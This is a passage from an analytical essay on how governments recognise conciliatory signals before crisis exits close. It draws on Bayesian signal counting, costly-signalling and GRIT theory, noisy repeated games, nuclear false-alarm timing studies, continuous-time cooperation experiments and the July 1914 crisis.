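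The side making a conciliatory move often thinks its meaning is obvious. Early in the Second World War, Germany and, to a lesser extent, Britain wanted to limit the targets they bombed. Each knew its own limits and its reasons for apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and wrongly assumed that the other side understood them. Both overestimated how accurately they could bomb, so neither knew what its restraint looked like from the ground. Subordinates can also obscure the message. In the late 1880s, Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands provoked each other. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy.

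Jervis also argued, in a later article, *War and Misperception*, that when an opponent does something unexpected and unwelcome, leaders usually decide that they have misread its motives rather than its situation. If Belden's guns stop halfway because a lorry has broken down, Arvia's ministers will probably suspect bad faith.

### Counting the signals

Some arithmetic shows how much evidence a suspicious government needs. Suppose Arvia's ministers put the chance that Belden wants out at 0.3, which is odds of 3 to 7. Suppose also that Belden would send a signal such as withdrawing its guns 60 percent of the time if it wanted out and 30 percent of the time if it didn't. A signal that is twice as likely from a sincere opponent doubles the odds under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The odds become 6 to 7 after one signal, 12 to 7 after two and 24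 to 7 after three, which are probabilities of 0.46, 0.63 and 0.77.

If they will hold fire only once their belief reaches 0.75, they need three signals. The first two, the guns and the offer, both come at noon and leave their belief at 0.63. The third comes at 17:00, when Belden lets a neutral doctor visit the prisoners, so their recognition time is five hours. Quicker staff work would not have shortened it, because they spent those hours waiting for Belden to send another signal.

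The threshold of 0.75 depends on how bad the ministers think each mistake would be. If L is the loss from holding fire for an opponent who is only playing for time, and M is the loss from bombarding one who wanted to stop, then holding fire is the better choice when the ministers' probability that the opponent wants to stop is above L/(L + M). This is 0.75 if L is three times M. Ministers who thought the two mistakes equally bad would need only 0.5, and the two signals at noon would be enough. If they thought an unnecessary war was three times as bad as falling for a trick, the threshold would be 0.25, and they would hold fire without any signal. Ministers who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about whether to hold fire.

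The calculation also assumes that the signals are independent. If Belden's president makes a statement, her ambassador repeats it and a newspaper prints it, Arvia has received one signal and should stay at 0.46. Even partial overlap means that the ministers need more signals. Suppose each signal after the first has an even chance of just repeating it, perhaps because the same official ordered both. After the first signal, a sincere Belden has an 80 percent chance of sending the next one and an insincere Belden has a 65 percent chance, so each further signal multiplies the odds that Belden is sincere by only 1.23. The ministers would then need eight signals instead of three.

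Signals are even less informative when the sender gives up almost nothing by sending them. If Belden can move guns at almost no sacrifice and knows that doing so impresses Arvia, it will move them even when it is insincere. If an insincere Belden did so 55 percent of the time, one withdrawal would raise the ministers' belief from 0.30 to 0.32, and they would need 23 such signals. At 60 percent, no number would be enough. A signal that an insincere Belden would send only 6 percent of the time would raise their belief to 0.81 by itself.

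Silence is also evidence. If the ministers expect a third signal by 15:00 and none comes, their belief that Belden is sincere should fall from 0.63 to 0.49, because a sincere Belden is less likely to stay silent than an insincere one. They would then need two more signals to reach 0.75. A bad telephone line can therefore lower their belief, unless they know about the fault.

In this arithmetic, the signals have the same effect whether they arrive together or one at a time, but Jervis thought the timing mattered with real people. His third hypothesis is that people find it easier to keep an existing image of an opponent if the contradictory information comes bit by bit, because they can overlook each piece or treat it as an exception. If a minister dismisses each signal as it arrives, her estimate will still be 0.3 after the third. If all three arrive at once, she may have to reconsider.

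### Signals that only a sincere opponent would send

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, modelled what makes a signal worth believing. His central result is that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states will take bigger risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones will. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain his model with simple payoffs. Two states each choose whether to cooperate, without knowing whether the other is benign or hostile. If neither cooperates, both score 0, and a state that cooperates alone scores −1. A benign state scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other's cooperation. A hostile state scores 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it exploits the other's cooperation, so it always does better by not cooperating.

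In a single round, a benign state should cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to be benign. At Arvia's 30 percent, two benign states would both refuse and score 0 when they could have scored 2. Kydd adds an earlier round with the same payoffs multiplied by a number called the stakes. A benign state will then cooperate in the second round if the other cooperated in the first.

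With these payoffs, a hostile state that cooperates in the first round loses an amount equal to the stakes, whatever the other state does. It then has a 30 percent chance of exploiting a benign partner in the second round and scoring 2, which is worth 0.6 on average, so it will fake cooperation if the stakes are below 0.6. A benign state gains an amount equal to the stakes by cooperating with a benign partner and loses the same amount by cooperating with a hostile one. With a 30 percent chance that its partner is benign, its average loss is only 0.4 times the stakes. It also has a 30 percent chance of scoring 2 in the second round, so it will cooperate if the stakes are below 1.5. When the stakes are between 0.6 and 1.5, only benign states cooperate in the first round, so a single cooperative act is enough to identify a state as benign.

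If Belden moved its guns behind the nearest hill, they could return in twenty minutes, so the move would hardly hinder a planned attack. If it sent them too far back to return before morning, it couldn't raid that night. It would lose the same protection whether or not it was hostile, but giving up the raid would be a sacrifice only if it had wanted one.

In Kydd's model, a suitable range of stakes exists however little the two sides trust each other, but it shrinks as trust falls. At 10 percent trust, with the same payoffs, it runs only from 0.2 to 0.25. A government would have to estimate very precisely how much an opponent it barely understands would lose from a gesture.

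Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played it for small sums at Purdue University. Each player knew her own type and the chance that her partner was benign, which was a third, a half or two-thirds. Costlier signals were indeed more informative. Benign players made less than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. If the two types had been equally common, a government that initially put the chance that the other side was benign at 0.3 would raise it to no more than 0.39 after a cooperative move at the lowest stakes, and to about 0.7 after one at the highest.

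Benign pairs also did best at middling stakes, as Kydd predicted, but they did much worse than his model implies. Even with high trust and the best stakes, only 54 percent of them cooperated in the second round. With low trust, 60 to 80 percent failed at stakes that should have been about right. Some of this was due to suspicion that lowered players' expected earnings. With high trust and first-round stakes of 0.6, a benign player could expect to earn 91 cents by cooperating in the first round and 65 cents by refusing. Benign players who refused when they should have cooperated also learned less from a partner's cooperation. They guessed the partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated.

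Yoder and Haynes accept that policymakers may be more rational than students. But the students knew the odds and saw every first move correctly, which a cabinet cannot expect to do during a crisis. Kydd applied his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Those efforts went on for years, while Arvia and Belden have only until 20:00.

### Osgood's small steps

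In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy that became known as GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side begins with small conciliatory moves, without waiting for an agreement. It varies the moves and takes larger risks only as the opponent responds. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, each step was to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation*, which suggests GRIT as an alternative to escalation in Ukraine, adds that the side making the moves announces them beforehand.

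*Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961) reports some of his examples. The United States might withdraw from some foreign bases, or make its early-warning system work in both directions, which would show that it did not intend to strike first. He thought that gestures had already done some good. After the Soviet Union returned captured crewmen from an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane, and Kennedy repeated that American U-2 spy flights had stopped, newspaper editorials in both countries changed markedly in how they portrayed the other side. (Editorials are a long way from war plans, though.)

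The early-warning proposal would do well by Kydd's standard, because a state planning a surprise attack would lose far more from it than a state that wasn't. Many small, reversible steps would do badly, because a hostile state could take them and later undo them. Kydd's model supports starting small when trust is low, but a gesture below a minimum size proves nothing about a state's intentions.

Jervis's third hypothesis is a problem for Osgood too, since a suspicious government can explain away a run of small concessions one at a time. Announcing the whole series in advance may help, because the opponent then knows that the steps belong together. But it also makes the steps less independent, and if one decision lies behind five steps, the opponent learns less from the fifth than if it had been decided separately.

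Jervis complained that Osgood and others who thought like him assumed the Soviet Union was basically content with the status quo and aggressive mainly out of fear, and offered little evidence for this assumption. He thought their argument with supporters of deterrence was really about Soviet intentions. According to *Unilateral Initiatives*, supporters of Osgood's strategy responded that conciliatory steps carried risks, but that a continued arms build-up was more dangerous.

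The best-known success came in June 1963, when Kennedy, who was familiar with Osgood's book, announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. By August the two superpowers and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. Both superpowers already had reasons to want a treaty and had been negotiating for years, so it is hard to say how much the announcement contributed. Kennedy was also responding to a long rivalry, not to an attack expected within hours.

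In *Flexibility and Firmness in Crisis Bargaining*, Danilovic and Clare (2021) classified how the main parties bargained in international crises between 1918 and 2015. Crises tended to end peacefully, without one-sided concessions, when both sides combined firmness with flexibility. War was most likely when both were only firm. Danilovic and Clare note that inducements alone can make a government look weak. Their finding suggests that a conciliatory move is safer when the government making it is visibly still able to fight, though governments that already want peace may be more flexible.

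### One misread move

In most crises both sides send and judge signals, and a mistaken judgement leads to an action that the opponent has to interpret in turn. The standard illustration is tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the opponent did last. It won a computer tournament held by the political scientist Robert Axelrod in 1980. Suppose A and B both play it, and in the second round A mistakes B's restraint for an attack.

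| Round | A | B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | holds back | holds back | Both start by cooperating |
| 2 | holds back | holds back | A thinks B attacked |
| 3 | attacks | holds back | A retaliates for round 2 |
| 4 | holds back | attacks | B retaliates for round 3 |
| 5 | attacks | holds back | A retaliates for round 4 |
| 6 | holds back | attacks | B retaliates for round 5 |

The alternation continues until somebody makes another mistake. If A overlooks B's attack in round 4, both hold back from round 5 onwards. If B instead mistakes A's restraint in round 4 for an attack, both attack from round 5 onwards. When errors are equally likely in each direction, the two players attack in half of their moves in the long run, however rare the errors are, because rarer errors end feuds less often as well as starting them less often.

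Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used tournaments, simulations and theory to compare ways of ending a feud that starts by mistake. A generous player sometimes lets an attack pass. If each player has a one-in-four chance of forgiving an attack, and the first act of forgiveness ends the feud, then the feud has only a 10 percent chance of surviving eight opportunities to forgive. A contrite player does not hit back when it is punished for its own mistake. Suppose B's gun goes off accidentally in round 2. A retaliates in round 3, B does not hit back in round 4, and the feud is over. Wu and Axelrod found that generosity was highly effective against players who had not adapted to errors, and that contrition was even better at quickly restoring cooperation among players who had.

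They define errors as mistakes in carrying out a choice, and contrition depends on a player knowing that it has made one. In the table, B did nothing wrong and A doesn't know that it misread B. Each therefore thinks its own attacks are justified and the other's are not, so contrition doesn't help. Generosity still does, but Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, found that the strategies that cope best with errors are generally the most forgiving, and that they are also easier to exploit. If an opponent always attacks a player of the generous kind described above, one in four of its attacks goes unpunished.

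*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) models players who, unlike tit-for-tat players, form beliefs about each other. A normal player wants peace if the other will keep it, while a bad one always attacks, and players occasionally mistake a peaceful act for a hostile one. If A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B is bad and misreads 10 percent of peaceful acts, one apparent attack should raise that estimate to 71 percent. If A misreads only 1 percent of them, the estimate should rise to 96 percent. Better observation therefore makes the remaining mistakes harder to undo, because A has less reason to think it has made one.

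What happens next depends on whether B knows about the mistake. If B does, it understands that A is acting out of fear and keeps making peaceful moves until A sees one correctly. Two normal players then always reach lasting peace. If B doesn't know, it sees only A's hostility and may decide that A is bad. For some levels of mistrust and error, a single misreading at the start is then enough to trap two normal players in permanent conflict. If players remember only the opponent's latest move, they cycle in and out of conflict. After enough rounds, they reason that any pair would probably have had an accident by then, so they can no longer infer much about the opponent from being in conflict.

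Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that the players care only about the current round, which makes the permanent trap more likely. A government that cared about next month might risk a peaceful move now to see whether the other side reciprocates. But mistakes may also be harder to correct in a real crisis than in these games, since one misread move can start a war and leave no later round.

### When distrust is right

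A government that refuses to see a pause as conciliatory may be right, since armies do use pauses to bring up ammunition and rest their troops. Jervis believed that leaders overestimate other states' hostility more often than they underestimate it, but he did not conclude that they should correct for this. They might reasonably accept several unnecessary quarrels to avoid trusting one real aggressor.

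A government that distrusts every offer can be right most of the time and still do worse than one that accepts them all. Suppose that three out of ten offers are sincere, that refusing a sincere one does 100 units of harm, and that accepting a false one does 20. A government that refuses all ten is right seven times but suffers 300 units of harm, while one that accepts all ten is wrong seven times but suffers only 140. If accepting a false offer does 60 units of harm, because the enemy returns with a fresh army, accepting all ten does 420 and distrust is the better policy.

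Certain opponents are also more likely to treat a concession as weakness. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, lecture notes on Jervis's 1976 book, advises that conceding is most dangerous when the other state is an aggressor and knows it. Such a state assumes that everyone else knows it too, and concludes that the concession was made out of fear. The danger is also greater if the other state is strong, has illegitimate claims, or gains something that makes its next demand easier to enforce. However, some aggressors sincerely believe in their claims, and standing firm against them may be riskier than conceding. In the river example, returning prisoners would add very little to Arvia's power, but handing over a bridge might add a lot.

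A pause may be sincere even if the enemy uses it for military purposes. American officials treated Communist activity during the 1967 Tet truce in Vietnam as a sign that North Vietnam was not ready to negotiate. Jervis wanted someone in the government to argue the opposite case from the same evidence. Almost any army would resupply during a truce, including one whose government hoped the truce would last. If a sincere enemy would resupply 80 percent of the time and an insincere one 95 percent, seeing it resupply should lower the estimated probability that it is sincere only from 30 percent to about 27 percent.

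Sometimes the two explanations predict the same behaviour for a long time. While Hitler demanded only areas where ethnic Germans lived, his actions were consistent with both unlimited ambition and a wish to unite the Germans. His takeover of the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939 was consistent only with unlimited ambition, and it convinced the appeasers that they had to stop him. They discovered their mistake because they had trusted him and then seen what he did. A government that rejects a sincere offer rarely discovers its mistake, because the war that follows looks much like the one it expected.

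## The race between recognition and closure

If everything in the river example had happened twice as fast, including the ministers' thinking, Arvia's order to cancel would still have reached the guns in time. The third premise therefore requires closure to speed up by more than recognition and action do.

### A model of the race

Leaders in a real crisis rarely know when they will come to believe an offer, or when it will lapse. In a simple model, which is only an illustration with invented numbers, both times are random. An exit is open at the start. Leaders recognise it at a rate r, so if r is 1/6 per hour, they take six hours on average. The exit closes at a rate c, so if c is 1/48 per hour, it lasts 48 hours on average. After leaders recognise the exit, carrying out their decision takes a fixed time, the action delay d, and the exit can still close during that time.

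The chance that recognition comes before closure is r/(r + c), which is 8/9 with these numbers. The exit must then survive the action delay, and the chance of that is exp(−cd), or 0.96 if the delay is two hours. The chance that leaders use the exit is the product of the two:

r/(r + c) × exp(−cd)

This comes to 0.85. The table gives the result when parts of the crisis run ten times faster.

| What speeds up tenfold | Mean recognition time | Mean time to closure | Action delay | Chance of using the exit |
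|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 hours | 48 hours | 2 hours | 0.85 |
| Closure | 6 hours | 4.8 hours | 2 hours | 0.29 |
| Recognition and closure | 36 minutes | 4.8 hours | 2 hours | 0.59 |
| All three | 36 minutes | 4.8 hours | 12 minutes | 0.85 |

When only closure speeds up, in 56 percent of crises the exit closes before anyone recognises it. In another 15 percent, leaders recognise the exit in time, but it closes while their order is on its way.

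Faster recognition recovers only part of the loss, because acting still takes two hours and the exit now lasts an average of 4.8 hours. Even leaders who recognised the exit instantly would have only a 66 percent chance of using it. A government that buys better intelligence analysis but keeps a slow chain of command will face this limit. If acting took no time, speeding up recognition and closure by the same factor would leave the chance at 8/9.

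### How much the assumptions matter

A constant closure rate means that an exit which has lasted forty hours is no more likely to close in the next hour than a new one. That is wrong for a scheduled bombardment, and for Fearon's horizon if the public steps come at regular intervals. Compared with a constant rate, a fixed deadline makes moderate speed-ups safer and extreme ones more dangerous. Suppose the exit closes at exactly 48 hours, and leaders take six hours on average to recognise it and two more to act. They will almost always succeed. If recognition and closure both run ten times faster, they still succeed 99 percent of the time. But if both run 24 times faster, the exit closes after two hours, and they always fail because acting still takes two hours. With a constant closure rate, they would have a 33 percent chance at that speed.

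Recognition doesn't have a constant rate either if leaders need several signals, as Arvia's ministers did. If they need three signals that take two hours each on average, recognition still takes six hours on average. The chance of using the exit in the slow crisis stays at 0.85, but when only closure speeds up it drops to 0.23 instead of 0.29, because leaders can no longer act on a single early signal. If two governments must each recognise the exit independently, and each takes six hours on average, the chances are 0.80 in the slow crisis and 0.18 in the fast one.

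The least realistic assumption is probably that recognition and closure times are independent. Gunfire, for example, can close an exit and also make the next offer harder to believe. Suppose that half of all crises are mild, with average times of two hours for recognition and 86 for closure, and half are severe, with averages of ten hours for each. The overall averages are still six and 48 hours, but leaders use the exit only 68 percent of the time. If danger instead made leaders recognize exits faster, so that they took an average of two hours when the exit lasted ten and ten hours when it lasted 86, they would use it 78 percent of the time.

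The model also makes leaders more passive than they are. Real leaders can postpone a bombardment while they think, which lowers the closure rate, and they may get a second exit after missing the first. If they have a 0.29 chance of using each of two independent exits, they have about an even chance of using at least one. The invented numbers would be hard to replace with real ones, because historians can often date the meeting at which a government accepted an offer but usually have to guess when it would have been too late.

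### Risk that builds up with each exchange

Faster cycles also fit more exchanges into the same hour. Suppose each exchange between two forces has one chance in a thousand of producing an irreversible step, such as sinking a ship. Over n exchanges, the chance of at least one such step is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The risk is 1 percent if the forces go through ten exchanges before a human reviews what is happening, and 63 percent if they go through a thousand.

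If reviews are hourly, ten exchanges between reviews means one every six minutes, and a thousand means one every 3.6 seconds. The reviewer then has a hundred times as many exchanges to check in the same hour. Keeping the risk at 1 percent would require either making each exchange a hundred times safer or holding a review every 36 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read a message. The arithmetic is the same as for Schelling's roulette box, with exchanges in place of days.

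The calculation exaggerates the danger if the risk depends on time instead of the number of moves. A patrol boat's chance of straying over a border, for example, depends mostly on how long it is at sea, not on how often it receives instructions. The calculation also assumes that each exchange carries an independent risk. If one system in a thousand has a fault that makes it take the irreversible step at the first opportunity, and the others never take it, the risk is 0.1 percent after either one exchange or a thousand. On the other hand, if each side becomes more alarmed as the exchanges continue, later ones may be riskier than the first.

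### False alarms and warning time

In the 1980s, researchers tried to put real numbers on a race of this kind, in the case of a false alarm of nuclear attack. The exit is to hold fire. Leaders recognise it when they learn that the alarm is false, and it effectively closes if they come to think that they must launch their missiles or lose them.

Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, calculated how much time an American president would have to decide how to respond to a missile attack. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast about twelve minutes. In both cases, officers had to detect the launch, confer and get confirmation from a second kind of sensor, and a launch order then needed at least three minutes to carry out. If everything went smoothly, the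 president would have about 20 minutes to decide in the first case and two and a half in the second. The submarine missile's flight time was 60 percent shorter, but the president's time to decide was almost 90 percent shorter, because the procedures took just as long. If the second sensor was slow, he would have no time to decide before a submarine's missile arrived.

A government could gain a few minutes by acting on either satellites or radar without waiting for the other to confirm the warning. Marsh calls this launch-on-warning, and uses launch-under-attack for a launch that waits for both. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, mathematically modeled the warning and launch sequence. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless they adopted launch-on-warning, and they cited evidence that both superpowers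 expected to do so in a serious crisis. Using false-alarm data from NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, they found that under launch-on-warning a false alarm severe enough to trigger a nuclear attack would occur about 50 percent of the time during a lengthy crisis.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) adapts this model to calculate the chance that an alarm is still unresolved when leaders must decide. If operators take y minutes on average to resolve an alarm and leaders have w minutes to decide, that chance is exp(−w/y). The separate *Appendix and Supplement* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) lists the values taken from the earlier work. The most likely resolution time is 3.5 minutes. Under launch-on-warning, the best guess for an American president's decision time is about 20 minutes for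 an apparent attack by land-based missiles and 3.25 minutes for one by submarine.

With those numbers, an alarm has a 0.3 percent chance of outlasting the decision time if it looks like a land-based attack and a 40 percent chance if it looks like a submarine attack. NORAD held 255 conferences on possible threats in 1983. At that rate, a thirty-day crisis would produce about 21. At least one would have a 6 percent chance of outlasting the decision time if all 21 looked like land-based attacks, and would be almost certain to do so if they all looked like submarine attacks. The result depends far more on the few minutes of decision time than on the exact number of alarms.

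Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by two of the three researchers, Sennott and Crissey. They counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. The number of such conferences rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, but Marsh attributed the rise to more sensitive equipment, more Soviet missile tests and new rules about when to confer. Only six alarms in those seven years were serious enough for NORAD to call the next level of conference. She also objected that Sennott and Crissey treated retaliation as automatic once an alarm had lasted too long, although only the president could order it.

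This second objection also applies to reading the 50 percent figure as the chance of a war. Barrett and colleagues interpret it as the chance of an unresolved alarm that might put a leader under great pressure to launch, and point out that Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how likely a crisis was. A president can also wait to see whether anything lands.

Marsh's estimates show how much depends on the launch policy. She assumed one serious false alarm a year. Under launch-on-warning, each could leave the president deciding whether to retaliate on weak evidence. Under launch-under-attack, the same situation would require a second false alarm within 27 minutes of the first, which would take more than 19,000 years on average.

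That number is reassuring only if the two alarms are independent and both are necessary, and Marsh calculated it for peacetime. The rules were apparently looser in a crisis. The appendix by Barrett and colleagues quotes Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. If intelligence officers already expected war, a single faulty sensor could be enough to produce that confidence. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

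Barrett and colleagues put the median chance of a mistaken launch by either country during a crisis at 0.3 percent a year, with a 90 percent range from 0.001 percent to 5 percent. The range is wide partly because the researchers had no historical cases from which to estimate the chance that a leader would launch on a convincing false warning in a crisis, so they let it be anything from zero to one.

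Their comparisons are more useful than the estimate. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so, the median would fall from 0.3 percent to 0.03 percent. In their model, the number of false alarms and the time operators take to resolve them stay the same, but leaders have more time to wait for the answer.

Commanders can also gain time to alert forces by accepting more false alarms. The Nautilus Institute (2026) describes such a doctrine for regional missile warning in its summary of a US Strategic Command instruction. This makes sense for troops who need to take shelter, since an unnecessary trip to a bunker does little harm, but it is more dangerous if the people receiving the warning may fire back.

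### When quicker reactions help

The strongest evidence against the third premise comes from experiments in which speed made people more cooperative. They use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had students at the University of California, Santa Cruz play it for 60 seconds at a time, in new random pairs each time. Two players who cooperated for the whole minute earned 10 points each. Depending on the version, a player who defected while the other cooperated earned 14 or 18 points a minute and the other earned nothing, while two players who both defected earned 4 or 8 each.

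In the continuous treatment, players could switch at any time and saw each other's switches almost immediately. In a second treatment, the minute was divided into eight turns, and players learned each other's choices only at the end of each turn. In a third, they made one choice for the whole minute. Once behaviour had settled, the median rate of mutual cooperation was 89 percent in continuous play, 25 percent with eight turns and zero with one.

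Friedman and Oprea then varied the number of turns between two and sixty. With two or four turns, cooperation never got started. Cooperation rose almost in a straight line as turns became shorter, and with sixty turns of one second each it was close to the level seen in continuous play. Since the total time and the payoffs stayed the same, the difference must have come from how quickly players could respond.

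Whether a player gains by defecting depends on how quickly the other player notices and retaliates. In the version that awards 18 to a lone defector and 4 for mutual defection, a player who defects with thirty seconds left gains 0.08 points if retaliation comes in 0.6 seconds, about the median. He then loses about 2.9 points over the rest of the minute, compared with continued cooperation. If retaliation takes fifteen seconds, he gains 2 points and loses only 1.5, so defecting leaves him better off.

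Quick reactions also reduce what a player loses by cooperating first. A player who stops defecting earns nothing until the other follows, and so loses 0.04 points if the other takes 0.6 seconds and a whole point if the other takes fifteen. Of the pairs in continuous play that did not start out cooperating, 95 percent eventually did, half of them within three seconds. When a player broke off cooperation before the last ten seconds, the pair restored it 85 percent of the time.

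Friedman and Oprea also derived a formula for the median rate of cooperation:

1 − √2 × xτ/(10 − y)

x is the lone defector's payoff, y is the payoff for mutual defection, and τ is the reaction lag as a share of the minute. For the version above, the formula predicts 96 percent cooperation in continuous play and 47 percent with eight turns. The students' actual rates were 89 and 50 percent. The formula depends on several simplifying assumptions, including that players don't mind small losses, and the researchers accept that other solutions to the game are possible.

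This is impressive because the students had a harder problem than the players in Schelling's game of surprise attack, who want to hold back as long as the other does. The students could always earn more at that moment by defecting. Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory in the early 1990s, when American airlines began using a computer system that let them change fares quickly and watch their rivals do the same. According to the US Department of Justice, this made it easier for them to cooperate on keeping prices high, which cost consumers up to $2 billion.

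In the race model, speeding everything up equally neither helps nor harms. These experiments suggest that it can help by changing incentives, which the model leaves out. If Arvia knew that Belden would answer any attack within a minute, Arvia would gain less from surprise, and Belden would risk less by pulling back its guns.

### A shorter game

*Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2011; revised version published in Econometrica, 2015) repeated the experiment with 192 people, mostly students at the University of Bologna. Players could change their action every 0.16 seconds and never met the same partner twice. The researchers varied the length of the game (20 or 60 seconds) and whether it ended on time or at random. In the random version, the computer decided at random at every tick whether to stop the game, so 20 or 60 seconds was only the average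 length.

| | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ending | 84 percent | 79 percent |
| Random ending | 85 percent | 47 percent |

The table gives the median share of time that a player spent cooperating. The 60-second game with a fixed ending confirmed the earlier result, with a median of 91 percent after the twelfth round. Players tended to defect just before a fixed ending, but with experience they waited longer, defecting a little over three seconds before the end instead of about six. Standard theory predicts that players will instead learn to defect slightly before each other until nobody cooperates.

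The more interesting comparison for a crisis is between the two games with random endings. Players could react equally fast in both, but the median cooperation rate fell from 85 percent in the longer game to 47 percent in the one likely to end sooner, and the mean fell from 67 percent to 52. Bigoni and colleagues calculated that players who take a second to react could sustain cooperation even in a game lasting two seconds on average, so 20 seconds should have been plenty. Yet only 66 percent of players began the shorter game by cooperating, compared with 75 percent in the longer one.

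This result gives some support to the idea that a mismatch of speeds causes harm, since the game ended sooner but the players reacted no faster. The same cut in length made little difference when the ending was fixed, so an unpredictable deadline may be worse than a short one. The game doesn't directly test the race model, though, because the players were deciding whether cooperation was worthwhile, and the end of the game only stopped their earnings.

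### From the laboratory to a crisis

Unlike the students, who always knew the other player's last move, governments often don't know what the other side has just done, and a fast response to a misread move can start a feud like the one between the two tit-for-tat players. In a 2007 theoretical paper that Bigoni and colleagues cite, Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz argued that firms cannot collude at all if they can adjust production quickly but observe each other only imperfectly. Speed helped the airlines partly because each could read the others' fares on a screen.

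The students could also simply copy what they saw the other player do, without having to judge anyone's intentions. In a crisis, a conciliatory move that is easy to reverse is weak evidence of sincerity, so quick reactions may produce more offers but make each one harder to believe.

Mistakes in the experiments cost the players very little. They earned five cents a point, and a switch in either direction usually changed their earnings by less than a cent. Some defected for a moment and came back, apparently out of boredom, and their partners usually forgave them. A navy that sinks a ship can't undo the sinking half a second later. If even a small share of defections had ended the game with a heavy loss for both players, the continuous treatment would have given them more opportunities for disaster, and it would be less reassuring that they repaired 85 percent of the breaks in cooperation.

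The experiments also had almost no action delay, since the computer put a switch into effect in under 50 milliseconds and players had no chain of command to go through. Friedman and Oprea left later studies to test noticeable lags in carrying out a switch, or rules that lock players into an action for a while. They also left open whether continuous play could ever make people worse off, and mentioned high-speed "flash" trading on Wall Street as a possible example.

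Military technology can speed up some parts of a crisis more than others. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that having to fight at machine speed could make unintended escalation more likely, but also that automation could give leaders more time by processing information and transmitting orders faster. In the race model, fighting at machine speed raises the closure rate, while faster processing and transmission shorten recognition time and the action delay. A government that buys both kinds of automation could end up with more time or less, depending on which effect is larger.

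## Exits closed without leaders knowing: July 1914

The fourth premise is that leaders often don't know when an exit is about to close. A president who doesn't know that an exit closes at 20:00 has no reason to hurry her ministers or postpone whatever is going to close it.

Slow news alone can leave leaders unaware that an exit has closed. The race model includes an exit that stays open for 48 hours on average. If the leaders' latest report that it was open is twenty hours old, there is a 34 percent chance that it has closed since. If the exit stayed open for only 4.8 hours on average and the report were just as old, the chance would be 98 percent.

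Armed forces can also close an exit without ministers noticing, even when the generals work in the same building. In a war plan with a fixed timetable, the irreversible step may come days earlier than ministers suppose. A standing order tells troops how to respond to an event, so they act without asking the cabinet when it happens. If Arvia's gunners had orders to fire at any boat that passed midstream, the boat bringing the prisoners home could have started the bombardment. Commanders with delegated authority may act first and report later. Other steps look minor to everyone except a few specialists, such as the railway officers who know which trains can't turn round.

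A standing order can also keep an exit open. On 1 August 1914, the French cabinet agreed to mobilise but kept its troops ten kilometres back from the German frontier. Anyone who crossed the line would face a court martial unless Germany launched a full-scale attack (Martel, 2014, *The month that changed the world*).

Leaders lose an exit unknowingly only if they didn't know what was closing it. A minister who knows that the exit will close when the trains leave at six, and lets them leave, has given it up. Many cases fall in between, with leaders taking a step they know could close the exit without knowing exactly when the point of no return will come. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, describes the policy of the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, in July 1914 as a "calculated risk" of this kind. Leaders who start a disastrous war also have a motive to claim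 afterwards that they didn't know.

### From Sarajevo to Belgrade

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Germany promised Austria-Hungary its unconditional support. On 23 July Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept a list of demands. The historian Annika Mombauer explains in 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914* that Austrian ministers had deliberately made the demands unacceptable. Serbia agreed to almost all of them, but Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July anyway. Russia backed Serbia, and France was Russia's ally. By 4 August Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain.

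Kaiser Wilhelm II read Serbia's reply on the morning of 28 July and concluded that there was no longer any reason for war. He proposed that Austria occupy Belgrade, the Serbian capital, which lay just across the border, and hold it as a pledge while the powers negotiated. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg did not send this "halt in Belgrade" proposal to Vienna until that night, after Austria had declared war. He told his ambassador there to avoid giving the impression that Germany wanted to hold Austria back. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, soon proposed much the same thing.

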